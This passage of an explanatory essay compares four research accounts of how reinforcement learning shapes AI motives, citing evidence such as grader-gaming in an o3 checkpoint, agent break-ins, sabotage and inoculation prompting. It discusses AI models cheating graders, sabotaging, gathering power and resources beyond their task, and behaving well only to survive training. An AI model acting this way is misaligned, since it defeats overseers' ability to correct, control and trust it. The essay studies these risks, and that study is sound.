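Researchers who broadly agree about these results disagree about what will happen as reinforcement learning grows.

Hubinger, who now works at Anthropic, considers training on long tasks the main danger. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he says existing models are fairly well aligned but argues that rewarding success over long periods, as in running a business, will select for models that care about long-term outcomes. Such models would have reason to gather power and resources, because these help achieve almost any outcome.

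*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, 2026) proposes that a model learns to portray many characters by predicting human writing in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. If the assistant cheats in an example, it is probably the kind of character who would also lie or sabotage, so the model shifts towards that character as a whole. The paper leaves open how well the account will hold as reinforcement learning makes up more of training.

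Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, as practice strengthens a habit. A model can earn high rewards without having any concept of reward, let alone wanting it. If this is right, training should produce a collection of learned tendencies, each tied to situations like those that formed it.

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Mallen and Shlegeris of Redwood Research propose that motives compete for influence over a model, and that a motive gains influence if it causes behaviour that training selects. A desire for reward can do this, as can a long-term ambition that makes a model behave well to survive training, or a mix of narrower motives that together score highly. These can produce the same behaviour, so predicting a model's motives also depends on which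 of them it is likely to develop in the first place.

| Account | Expected as reinforcement learning grows | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Aims and resource gathering that outlast the assigned task | Agents trained on months of work still stop when the task ends |
| Marks and colleagues | Side effects that depend on what the training implies about the assistant's character | Permission to cheat makes no difference to the side effects |
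| Turner | Stronger habits, tied to familiar situations | Behaviour changes when only beliefs about reward change |
| Mallen and Shlegeris | More influence for motives that track what training selects | Long training with flawed graders leaves grader-following unchanged |

Inoculation prompting is the best evidence for the persona account. A theory based only on which actions earn reward would not predict that one sentence of permission in the prompt removes most of the sabotage. The persona account explains the late o3 checkpoint less well, because few characters in human writing care how an automated grader scores quotation marks.

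That checkpoint fits Mallen and Shlegeris's account better. Its sensitivity to the grader grew during training, as one would expect if attending to the grader worked in many environments. This growth is evidence against the idea that training leaves only blind habits, but it is compatible with Turner's account, because training can also reinforce the habit of thinking about graders. The momentum in the break-ins, and the misbehaviour that persisted in agentic tasks after disappearing from chat, are roughly what Turner's account would suggest. Olmo's negative result is some evidence against a simple version of the selection account, but the theory includes no estimate of how much training the effect should need.

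These two accounts are largely compatible with the persona model. Pretraining may determine which characters and motives are available, and reinforcement learning which of them become stronger. If so, developers can influence the outcome by fixing graders that reward cheating and by controlling what the training implies about the model. The wide spread in Gray Swan's cheating rates suggests these choices matter.

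Hubinger's prediction has had the least direct testing. The break-ins lasted hours, every agent was working on an exercise people had set, and Mythos 5 looked only for resources it needed for its exercise. A model trained on months-long projects would be rewarded for keeping money, accounts or influence from one assignment to the next, and single-task tests would not show whether keeping them had become one of its goals.
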